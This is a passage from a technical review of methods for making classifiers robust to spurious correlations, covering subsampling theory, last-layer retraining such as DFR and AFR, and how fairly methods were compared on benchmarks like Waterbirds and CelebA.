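Suppose a class of 10,000 points has its centre at −4 and a class of 100 points has its centre at +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest point of the large class is at about −4 + 3.72 = −0.28, and the lowest point of the small class is at about 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. The boundary falls halfway between them, at 0.70, which is 0.7 standard deviations closer to the small class than the ideal boundary at 0. This raises the small class's error rate about fifteenfold, from 0.003% to 0.048%. If we discard 9,900 points from the large class, the extreme points of both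 classes are on average equally far from their centres, and the boundary returns to 0, give or take 0.3.

How far the boundary shifts depends on the tails of the class distributions. Suppose instead that each class has a uniform distribution of width 1. The most extreme point then lies about 0.0001 from the end of the range in a sample of 10,000, and about 0.01 from it in a sample of 100. Training on the full data therefore shifts the boundary by only about 0.005. Subsampling removes this shift on average but adds a typical random error of about the same size, so it has no benefit here, as Chaudhuri and colleagues proved more generally.

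The error rates in the normal example are tiny because one-dimensional classes must be very far apart for a boundary to separate them perfectly. Even when the classes overlap, a classifier with many features can separate the training data, as large networks do. Chaudhuri and colleagues extended their results to higher dimensions, but under extra conditions on the distance between the classes and the degree of imbalance.

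### What changes when the groups are unequal?

Unequal groups within each class tilt the boundary instead of shifting it sideways. We can picture the waterbirds as two clouds of points, a large one for birds on water and a small one for birds on land. If the large cloud's tail reaches far enough, its outermost points lie closer to the boundary than any point in the small cloud. The small cloud then has no influence, and training produces the same classifier as it would with no waterbirds on land.

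Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that this happens when the difference in reach between the large and small groups exceeds the distance between their centres, plus a small allowance for chance. Subsampling then reduces the worst-group error.

That condition holds only when the spurious cue is weak. With the group sizes in Waterbirds and normal distributions, the difference in reach within each class is about one standard deviation. Two groups whose centres are that far apart overlap heavily, and guessing the background from such a feature would be right only about 69% of the time. Real water and forest backgrounds are far easier to tell apart. With a stronger cue, the same geometry still tilts the boundary, but only until the two groups in a class come equally close to it.

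The memorisation account applies only in the opposite case, where the spurious cue is more reliable than the core feature. The two accounts therefore mostly describe different situations, and memorisation seems to be the better explanation when the cue is as clear as the Waterbirds background.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested their ideas on features from a fine-tuned ResNet-50. Retraining its last layer on a group-subsampled dataset raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. They then reduced the 2,048 features to the four combinations that explain about 99% of the variance. Subsampling still raised worst-group accuracy, from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA.

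A linear classifier with four features has little capacity to memorise thousands of images, so the benefit of balancing doesn't always depend on memorisation. But the experiment compared subsampling only with ERM. Upweighting might have worked just as well, because the training data are probably not separable with four features, so the weights would keep their effect. The researchers also plotted the leading feature for each group and found long tails that looked nothing like a uniform distribution. The tail account is therefore possible for these datasets, but the plots don't show that the tails cause the failures.

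### When is moving the boundary enough?

If the only problem is that the decision boundary lies too close to the small class, one could move it back and keep all the data. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) worked out when this is enough for two normally distributed classes of unequal size, with many features and no spurious attribute.

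In this setting, too, the rare class suffers more from overfitting. A maximum-margin classifier pushes every training point that would otherwise fall short of the margin exactly onto its edge. In a simulation with 10,000 points, 4,000 features and a rare class making up 15% of the data, this happened to more than half of the rare class. The classifier does not shift new examples this way, which is why many of them land on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

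The error rates on new examples approach

$$\text{rare class: } \Phi(-s-\beta_0), \qquad \text{common class: } \Phi(-s+\beta_0)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *s* measures how well the classifier's direction separates the classes, and *β*<sub>0</sub> is the position of the boundary, which is negative when the classes are unequal. Take invented values of *s* = 1.5 and *β*<sub>0</sub> = −1. The rare class then has an error of 31% and the common class 0.6%. Moving the boundary to *β*<sub>0</sub> = 0 gives both an error of 6.7%.

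Lyu and colleagues move the decision boundary by requiring a larger margin for the rare class, which is called margin rebalancing. Unlike a weight on the loss, this changes the constraints that define the maximum-margin classifier, so its effect doesn't fade with training. They proved that margin rebalancing shifts the boundary without changing its direction.

Whether the shift matters depends on the number of features per rare example. Call this number *r*, and let *m* be half the distance between the class centres. As the number of features grows, their theorem distinguishes three cases:

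- If *r* is far below *m*², both error rates approach zero without any adjustment.
- If *r* lies between *m*² and *m*⁴, the ordinary classifier gets almost every rare example wrong, but a suitable shift brings both error rates close to zero.
- If *r* is far above *m*⁴, no shift does better than guessing.

So for unequal classes, discarding data is not the only remedy that still works after long training. Spurious correlations are harder to fix by shifting the boundary, because they distort its direction. In Waterbirds, shifting the boundary would help one small group at the expense of the other, as class balancing does, and the classifier would rely on the background as much as before.

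### How much could the discarded examples have taught?

An ideal method might still use the common examples to learn about the rare ones. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked how much any method could gain from them. They measured the minimax excess risk, which is how much more error the best algorithm must make than the best possible classifier on the hardest problem of a given kind.

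Their problems have one feature between 0 and 1 and probabilities that change smoothly with it. In the case of unequal classes, the excess error of any algorithm on a balanced test set is, in the worst case, at least

$$\frac{1}{600\; n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of rare examples. The number of common examples doesn't appear in the formula. Even with unlimited data on the common class, a learner must still find out where the rare class is more likely than the common one, and only rare examples can reveal that.

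A simple method achieves the same rate. It subsamples the data, divides the range into bins, and predicts the more frequent class in each bin. Its excess error is at most a constant divided by the cube root of *n*<sub>min</sub>. Subsampling is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but halving the excess error at this rate takes eight times as many rare examples.

For unequal groups, the answer depends on how much the groups overlap. Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap *τ* as 1 when both groups have the same distribution of inputs and 0 when they share no inputs. The lower bound becomes

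$$\frac{1}{200\,\bigl[(2-\tau)\,n_{\min} + \tau\,n_{\text{maj}}\bigr]^{1/3}}$$

With 100 rare and 10,000 common examples, the quantity in square brackets is 200 with no overlap, 299 with 1% overlap, and 1,190 with 10% overlap. The 10% overlap lowers the bound by 45%, so a better method than subsampling might exist. Subsampling is optimal, again up to a constant, when the overlap is far below the ratio of rare to common examples (1% here).

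The researchers also trained networks to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats helped little or not at all, and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. These networks used weighted losses and early stopping, so the shortage of rare examples also limited methods that kept all the data.

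This result applies to the worst case, and real problems are often easier. In published results that Chatterji and colleagues collected, class subsampling was 3.2 points behind the best method on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 6.4 points behind on a version of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The common examples that subsampling discarded evidently held some usable information.

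Waterbirds has structure that the theorem leaves out. Whole images of birds on land and on water hardly overlap, which would make subsampling look optimal. But a gull looks much the same on either background, so a method that could isolate the bird would learn from every image. Chatterji and colleagues similarly conclude that beating subsampling requires knowing how the groups differ.

The result for groups also assumes that an input has the same label probabilities in both groups. This is reasonable for complete photographs. It fails for a network whose features mostly encode the background, because a water background appears with waterbirds in the large groups and with landbirds in a small one.

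### A case where discarding data never improves accuracy

The minimax result shows that subsampling may lose little, not that it gains anything. *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (Chen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where the gain disappears. It assumes that the probability of the rare class depends on a weighted sum of the features in a known way, as in logistic regression, and that the model has the correct form. Its motivating example is online advertising, where fewer than one impression in a thousand may lead to a purchase.

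Chen and colleagues kept every rare example and a fraction of the common ones, then corrected the estimates for the sampling. This generally made the estimates more variable than using all the data, but over a certain range of sampling rates it did no harm, because the small number of rare examples already limited the precision. Subsampling reduced computation, and they chose the sampling rate by weighing that reduction against the loss of precision.

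The discarded examples contain information that a learner with the right model can use. Subsampling improves accuracy when a learner would otherwise use the common examples badly, for instance by learning to rely on the background.

### Which assumptions fail in real networks?

The linear theories assume fixed features, but a deep network learns its features during training. A balanced dataset might change which features the network learns as well as how its last layer combines them, and the theories cover only the last layer. In practice, the size of the margin also does not predict group accuracy, as the next section explains.

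Their other main assumption is that the model separates the training data perfectly. This holds for most large image networks but not for BERT on MultiNLI, so the argument that the weights' effect fades during training doesn't strictly apply there. Regularisation, early stopping and batch normalisation also keep ordinary training from reaching the maximum-margin limit.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also assume that every group has the same spread, but LaBonte and colleagues usually found more spread in the smaller group of a class. With more spread, a small group's examples extend further than they otherwise would, which would push the boundary back, so the theory may overstate the effect of unequal sample sizes.

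None of these accounts explains well why Hill and colleagues saw no collapse on Waterbirds during long training with group upsampling.

The memorisation account also predicts that larger models should do worse under upweighting, yet LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks usually did better with suitable class balancing. Pretraining may be the reason. If a network can already recognise birds and hair well, its core features are less noisy, and relying on them leaves fewer examples to memorise. In the artificial dataset described above, reducing the variance of the core features from 100 to 25 would cut the number of points to memorise from about 476 to about 68. That is well below the 300 exceptions, so relying on the core features would require less memorisation than relying on the spurious feature, even without discarding any data.

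## Do the gains come from better features or from a better last layer?

On the standard benchmarks, most of the gains come from a better last layer. Ordinary training usually produces good core features, but the last layer relies too heavily on the spurious ones. Refitting that layer on balanced data brings worst-group accuracy close to that of group DRO. The choice of network and its pretraining affect the features far more than robust training does.

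ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class, using different weights for each. If the network misclassifies waterbirds on land, either the features carry too little information about the bird, or the last layer gives the background too much weight.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method that changes only the last layer. They called it deep feature reweighting, or DFR:

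1. Train the whole network by ERM on the unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Apply group subsampling to a held-out set with group labels.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these examples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the weights.

The held-out set is normally the validation set, which for Waterbirds gives 4 × 133 = 532 balanced images. That is far fewer than the 2,048 features, so the method adds an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

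The table compares worst-group accuracies. The group DRO scores are the ones Liu and colleagues published, and CivilComments has its eight identities scored separately.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR averages 81.5% and group DRO 82.0%, and the only sizeable gap between them is on MultiNLI. DFR needs no group labels on the training set, but it fits weights to the validation data, which group DRO uses only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set.

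A second version of DFR takes the balanced subset from the training set instead. It scored lower on every dataset, with 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the network has already fitted the rare training examples, so the features it computes for them no longer resemble those of new examples from the same groups.

To avoid this problem, they removed the rare groups from the data that trained the network and used them only for the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments. The CelebA network had trained on no blond men, yet its features were good enough to classify them about as well as group DRO does.

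This last version uses the same data and labels as group subsampling, so the two are easy to compare. It reached 89.9% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA and 73.0% on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues reported 89.1%, 85.6% and 68.9% for group subsampling. Although the scores come from separate experiments, they suggest that discarding most of the data is useful for the last layer but unnecessary, perhaps harmful, for the features.

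### How good are the features from ordinary training?

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on birds pasted onto a plain grey background. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When every training image had the usual background for its bird, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the spurious background had hardly damaged the bird features that the networks learned.

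Retraining more of the network did not help. Refitting the last two layers on the balanced validation data gave the same 93.1% on Waterbirds as refitting one, and slightly less on CelebA. Training all the layers from scratch on that data gave only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, because a few hundred images are far too few to learn features, though they are enough to reweight existing ones.

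### Does robust training improve the features?

DFR can also be used to compare the features that different training methods learn. If a method does better because of its features, it should keep its lead after every network's last layer is refitted in the same way. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, ran this test on ERM, class upsampling, group upsampling and group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after DFR. Both upsampling methods and group DRO used early stopping, except for the two upsampling runs on MultiNLI. The CivilComments results are for the coarse version of the dataset.

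| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 / 91.1 | 44.0 / 89.4 | 67.5 / 72.6 | 61.0 / 78.8 |
| Class upsampling | 74.5 / 89.1 | 76.8 / 89.6 | 68.0 / 72.2 | 78.9 / 76.9 |
| Group upsampling | 77.4 / 90.7 | 83.7 / 89.8 | 62.0 / 71.6 | 74.7 / 77.0 |
| Group DRO | 90.7 / 89.9 | 90.6 / 91.1 | 73.5 / 73.3 | 80.4 / 77.3 |

Before retraining the last layer, the best and worst methods differ by 12 points on MultiNLI and by 47 on CelebA. Afterwards, they differ by at most 2 points on any dataset, and ERM does best on two of the four datasets. DFR hardly improves the best group DRO models, whose last layers already seem close to optimal.

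The same test helps explain why early stopping and weight decay matter so much. On CelebA, group upsampling scored 83.7% with early stopping and 49.1% at the end of training. After DFR, the two networks scored 89.8% and 85.4%. Most of the 35-point drop therefore happened in the last layer, though the 4-point gap that remained after DFR suggests that long training also harmed the features a little. With ERM on CelebA, zero weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it.

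The comparison left out group subsampling, and it can miss differences of about 3 points because DFR does not always find the best last layer. On CivilComments, DFR lowered group DRO's score by that much. On MultiNLI, the group DRO run reached only 73.5%, compared with about 78% in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues and by Idrissi and colleagues, so better-tuned group DRO might have produced better features there.

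### What do architecture and pretraining contribute?

Izmailov and colleagues then kept ERM and varied the network, training 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy after DFR rose almost linearly with average accuracy, and convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

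The effect was larger on MultiNLI. After DFR, BERT Base reached 73.8%, BERT Large 76.6% and DeBERTa Large, a later language model, 84.8%. BERT Base without pretraining reached 45.4%. Replacing BERT Base with DeBERTa Large thus raised the score by 11 points, and pretraining BERT Base raised it by 28, while the choice among the four training methods changed it by less than 2.

Some of the features come entirely from pretraining. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a last layer fitted to the balanced validation images. Training it on Waterbirds beforehand raised this to 92.9%. The same training raised ConvNeXt Large only from 94.0% to 94.3%, and many Waterbirds species are classes in its pretraining data. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. On MultiNLI, by contrast, training on the task raised BERT Base from 37.4%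 to 73.8%.

### Retraining without group labels

DFR still needs group labels on the held-out set. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues replaced its group balancing with class balancing and retrained the last layer on half of the validation set.

| Balancing in the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 41.9 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 |
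| Groups (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

On average, class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for retraining without balancing. In percentage points, balancing closed about three quarters of the gap between unbalanced retraining and DFR. It did not help on MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size.

The researchers also varied the number of worst-group examples while keeping the total fixed. On CelebA, full balance meant 92 faces from each group, and the 25% setting had 23 blond men (the worst group) and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four datasets, the 25% setting produced 67% of the total improvement over ERM.

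LaBonte and colleagues got their most surprising result by splitting a dataset at random. They trained a network on 95% of the data, then retrained its last layer on the other 5%, using class balancing both times. This improved worst-group accuracy on every benchmark except MultiNLI, by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data. They called it a "free lunch" because it required no extra data and no group labels, even for tuning. They could not explain why the new last layer should be fairer than the old one, since both parts of the split had the same group imbalance.

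### Neural collapse and wide margins

Two years later, Hill and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, set out to explain the free lunch. They began with neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average late in training. Large groups dominate that average, so the last layer might learn to separate typical waterbirds on water from typical landbirds on land. Held-out examples would not have collapsed this way, so retraining on them could move the last layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which some theory links to better worst-group accuracy.

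They measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\bigr)$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, the two Σ are covariance matrices, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used because the inverse may not exist. The measure is zero when every example is at its class average. For ResNet-50, an exact calculation would need about 150 gigabytes of memory to hold the matrices, so the researchers estimated the trace from products with random vectors, which took about 2 megabytes.

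Neural collapse did not occur on any of the four benchmarks within the usual number of epochs, or even after more than three times as many steps. The values for training and held-out features stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

The choice of features weakens this result somewhat. The researchers used 100,352 features per image, which is 49 × 2,048, so they probably measured the features before ResNet-50 averages them over 49 positions in the image. The last layer receives only the averages, which could have collapsed further than the features they measured.

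The margin half of the explanation also failed. For each group, Hill and colleagues measured the correlation between test accuracy and the smallest margin among the group's correctly classified held-out examples. The correlations were about 0.28 on Waterbirds, around 0.5 on CelebA, between 0.2 and 0.5 on MultiNLI, and close to zero on CivilComments. The retrained last layer was also still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

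### What happens when the group ratio changes?

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out data have better-balanced groups. They defined the group ratio as the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples within a class, which is naturally about 0.05 in Waterbirds. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in the training data and, separately, in the held-out data. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes equal in size.

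For a fair comparison, ordinary training also used the held-out examples. On Waterbirds, for instance, the comparison was between a network trained on 80% of the data and then retrained on the held-out 20%, and a network trained on all of the data.

Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A network retrained at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained normally at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The pattern also held for a small Swin Transformer on the two image datasets.

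The worst-group accuracies of ordinary and retrained networks were closely correlated on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with an average *r* above 0.9. The correlation was weaker on the other two datasets, CelebA (average about 0.74) and MultiNLI (about 0.80), and one CelebA coefficient was only 0.35.

These correlations support the explanation less strongly than the accuracies do, because two methods' accuracies can rise and fall together while one stays well ahead. The paper lists one coefficient for each held-out ratio, so each was presumably computed across different ratios in the training data. If so, a high *r* means that the first stage still affected worst-group accuracy after retraining, which leaves some room for differences in the features.

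The researchers also tested retraining on the benchmarks with their natural group ratios. Without class balancing in either stage, retraining matched ordinary training to within one standard deviation or did worse. On MultiNLI, ordinary training beat every version of retraining.

### Where did the free lunch come from?

Hill and colleagues give two reasons why class-balanced retraining looked so good in 2023. First, the baseline was weak because the earlier experiments balanced classes by upsampling, which collapses during long training on CelebA and CivilComments. The new last layer was therefore repairing damage that upsampling had caused. Second, the Waterbirds retraining data came from the validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Retraining on this data reached 88.0% even without deliberate balancing.

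These two reasons explain most of the free lunch, but perhaps not all. LaBonte and colleagues also reported a gain on Waterbirds when both parts of the split came from the training set. Neither reason seems to apply there, because the held-out part was as skewed as the rest and upsampling does not collapse on Waterbirds.

The 2023 paper also introduced SELF, which adjusts the existing last layer on a small set of held-out examples, chosen because a fully trained network and an early-stopped one disagree about them. SELF reached 83.9% on CelebA. Choosing the examples at random reached 80.2%, while class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set reached only 73.7%. Random choice does not improve group balance, so its advantage over retraining may come from limiting how far the last layer moves. It may also be chance, because the random runs had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

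### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, took a different route to retraining without group labels. Their method, AFR, trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data. It then retrains the last layer on the other 20%, giving example *i* a fixed weight

$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)$$

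where *n*<sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> is the size of the example's class in the held-out part, and *p̂*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct class. With *γ* = 4.4, an example with a probability of 5% has about 52 times the weight of one from the same class with a probability of 95%. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

AFR and JTT both emphasise examples that a first model got wrong. Unlike JTT, AFR can use a fully trained first model, because it looks for mistakes on data that the model wasn't trained on. On average, AFR added 6% to the running time of ERM, compared with 205% for JTT.

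Hill and colleagues describe AFR as implicit group balancing, and the weights on Waterbirds support this. The four groups each make up between 1% and 73% of the training data, but received between 15% and 31% of the total weight with *γ* = 4.4. Setting *γ* to zero leaves only the class weights, which turns AFR into class-balanced retraining.

AFR can't balance the groups in CelebA. It gives high weights to blond women as well as blond men, and there are many more blond women, so no value of *γ* came close to equal shares. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find balancing weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it failed too. AFR's worst-group accuracy was 82.0%. When the researchers used the true group labels to weight the groups equally, retraining the same kind of last layer reached as much as 86%. On this dataset, the lack of group information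 limited AFR more than poor features did.

### What does retraining still add?

Hill and colleagues expect DFR to be roughly the upper limit for retraining methods that use no group labels. Retraining is still practical because it needs group labels, if any, only for the small held-out set it balances, and because fitting a linear layer to stored features takes minutes.

Retraining the last layer can also make up for a poor choice of balancing method during full training. On CelebA, upweighting the classes during full training gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining that network's last layer with class balancing raised the accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best fully trained network, which used class subsampling. In three combinations of balancing methods, two on CivilComments and one on CelebA, retraining beat every fully trained network by at least one standard deviation.

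Group subsampling keeps its advantage over upsampling and upweighting when researchers retrain only the last layer. On CelebA, DFR consistently did better with group subsampling than with either alternative, regardless of how the network was originally trained.

### Are features better without balancing?

If balancing mainly helps the last layer, it might be best to leave the data unbalanced while the network learns its features. In 2020, Kang and colleagues got their best results on image recognition with many rare classes by training the network without resampling, then retraining the last layer with balanced classes.

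Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, studied a simple model in which the same thing happens. Each input has *N* dimensions and a label *y* of +1 or −1, and is generated as

$$x = y\,\frac{w_0}{\sqrt{N}} + \xi$$

where *w*<sub>0</sub> is the direction that separates the classes and *ξ* is random noise. The model learns a single feature, a direction *ŵ*. The quality of the feature is its overlap with the true direction, *m* = *ŵ*·*w*<sub>0</sub>/*N*, which equals 1 for a perfect match.

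They found that *m* is highest with no reweighting, however unequal the classes are, provided that both classes have the same amount of noise and the decision boundary lies midway between their centres. The result then holds for a wide range of losses and classifiers. They derived it using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't mathematically rigorous, but simulations closely matched the result.

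A simple average shows why. Multiplying an input by its label gives a noisy copy of *w*<sub>0</sub>, and the copies from both classes are equally noisy, so the least noisy average weights every example equally. With 90 examples of one class and 10 of the other, giving each class half of the total weight makes the average as noisy as an equally weighted one over 36 examples, while subsampling to 10 examples per class leaves only 20.

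The model has no spurious attribute, which limits what it implies for the benchmarks. Most waterbird images share a water background, so an unweighted average would point partly towards the water. The DFR experiments are better evidence that unbalanced training does little harm to the features on these benchmarks.

### When do the features matter?

Reweighting can't recover information that the features lack. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half, and labeled each image by the vehicle. When the digit matched the label in every training image, a new last layer could not classify the vehicles accurately. When it matched in 99% of them, a new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy. With easier images in the bottom half, such as clothing, a new last layer worked well even when the digit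 always matched the label.

The results can also depend on pretraining. Without it, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has too few images to learn good features from scratch, but still reached 85.0% on the much larger CelebA.

Retraining the last layer does less to correct the tendency of standard ImageNet networks to recognise objects by texture. A ResNet-50 followed the shape in only 21.4% of images where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%, but accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 60.3%.

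Sometimes the information exists in the network but doesn't reach the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers and reported significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### What could elaborate methods still gain?

A high score from a method that trains the whole network is not in itself evidence of better features. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), for example, trains a second network to give similar features to examples of the same class that a first network labelled differently. It scored 88.8% on CelebA, well above AFR and JTT, but DFR scored 88.3% and 89.4% there in two experiments with networks trained by plain ERM.

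Newer methods may be an exception. SCER adds loss terms meant to change the features, and its largest lead over group DRO was on MultiNLI. That is also the dataset where a better language model helped most and where DFR fell furthest short of group DRO. Fitting the same balanced last layer to features from SCER, group DRO and ERM would show how much of SCER's lead comes from the features.

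## Were the published comparisons between methods fair?

Many of the published comparisons were unfair. Papers often compared new methods with a poorly tuned version of ERM, and some supposedly label-free methods used group labels to choose their hyperparameters. Either problem can change worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points, which is larger than the differences between most of the methods.

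### How strong was the ERM baseline?

Liu and colleagues reported a 16-point lead for JTT over ERM, but it almost disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues reran both methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy on each dataset.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Liu and colleagues | 47.2 | 72.6 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
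| JTT, Liu and colleagues | 81.1 | 86.7 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| JTT, Idrissi and colleagues | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| JTT's lead in 2021 | 33.9 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| JTT's lead in the rerun | −4.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 6.5 |

On the image datasets, the lead disappeared mainly because ERM improved by 32.5 points on CelebA and 12.9 on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, ERM's score hardly changed while JTT's fell by 5 points, so a weak baseline can't explain that result.

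Both teams used the same pretrained networks, so the networks don't explain the difference either, but the number of candidate models available in tuning might. Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the stopping point, which gave them 3,000 candidate ERM models for CelebA (50 settings with 60 epochs each). They had only 350 for each text dataset, where ERM gained little.

The stopping point probably mattered a great deal. The five best ERM settings on CelebA all used a weight decay of 0.1, but Sagawa and colleagues got only 37.8% from ERM with a penalty of the same size, so strong regularisation isn't enough by itself. When Idrissi and colleagues ruled out both early stopping and strong weight decay, ERM's average over the four datasets fell to 64.1%, close to the 61.3% in the 2021 results.

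Still, 79.7% is unusually high for ERM on CelebA. In their later rerun, Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned ERM by worst-group accuracy and got 55.1%. The SCER paper reproduces a score of 62.6% from Yang and colleagues. JTT's published scores would still be about 10 points above the ERM average of Pezeshki and colleagues. The original baseline was weak, but the claim that JTT adds almost nothing depends heavily on one very successful search.

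A precedent came from domain generalisation, where a model has to work on data from a source it never trained on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed for that field in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender, lists this test bed among several independent benchmarks with mixed results, in which ERM sometimes matched or beat the methods meant to replace it. Lopez-Paz later worked on the balancing experiments with Idrissi, and their paper cites the 2020 paper when it describes tuning with little supervision as an open problem.

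### How much do group labels in the validation data help?

Liu and colleagues disclose JTT's use of group labels in their abstract, and they call the labels essential for tuning. They defend this use by arguing that labelling a small validation set costs much less than labelling the training set. The saving depends on the dataset. By the counts of Yang and colleagues, the validation set is 12% of the size of the training set in CelebA, 25% in Waterbirds and 40% in MultiNLI.

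Idrissi and colleagues measured what these labels contribute by selecting each method's best model again, this time by average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The last column is the original score minus the reported drop.

| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Drop | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 |
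| JTT | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |

Without validation labels, JTT falls below ERM, and group subsampling overtakes group DRO. Group subsampling may lose the least because its accuracy is stable over long training and varies little among its best settings, so there are fewer bad models to pick when the selection criterion is poor.

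Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it. The numbers support this, though not by a wide margin. Compared with ERM without group labels, using the labels for validation adds 15.6 points, using them for training through group subsampling adds 10.5, and using them for both adds 20.9.

*SAGE* reports an even larger effect for JTT on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without. For Learning from Failure, a related method that first trains a deliberately biased model, the scores are 77.2% and 24.4%. These figures deserve some caution because each method's average accuracy is exactly the same with and without group labels, which is unlikely if the models were selected differently. The averages may contain a copying error.

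### Can the classes replace the groups?

Average accuracy is a particularly bad criterion on these datasets because a model can score well on it while doing poorly on the rare class. Worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, is a better criterion and also needs no group labels. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, covering 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, and found this criterion "surprisingly effective". The large drops in the previous table therefore overstate how much performance is lost without group labels.

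In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) list two sets of scores for BAM, which upweights the mistakes of a deliberately biased first model. One set used group labels for tuning, and the other came from choosing the model with the smallest accuracy gap between classes. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 71.2% with the labels and 70.8% without them. On CivilComments, it was 79.3% both ways. LaBonte and colleagues also found that worst-class accuracy worked well for choosing among forms of class balancing.

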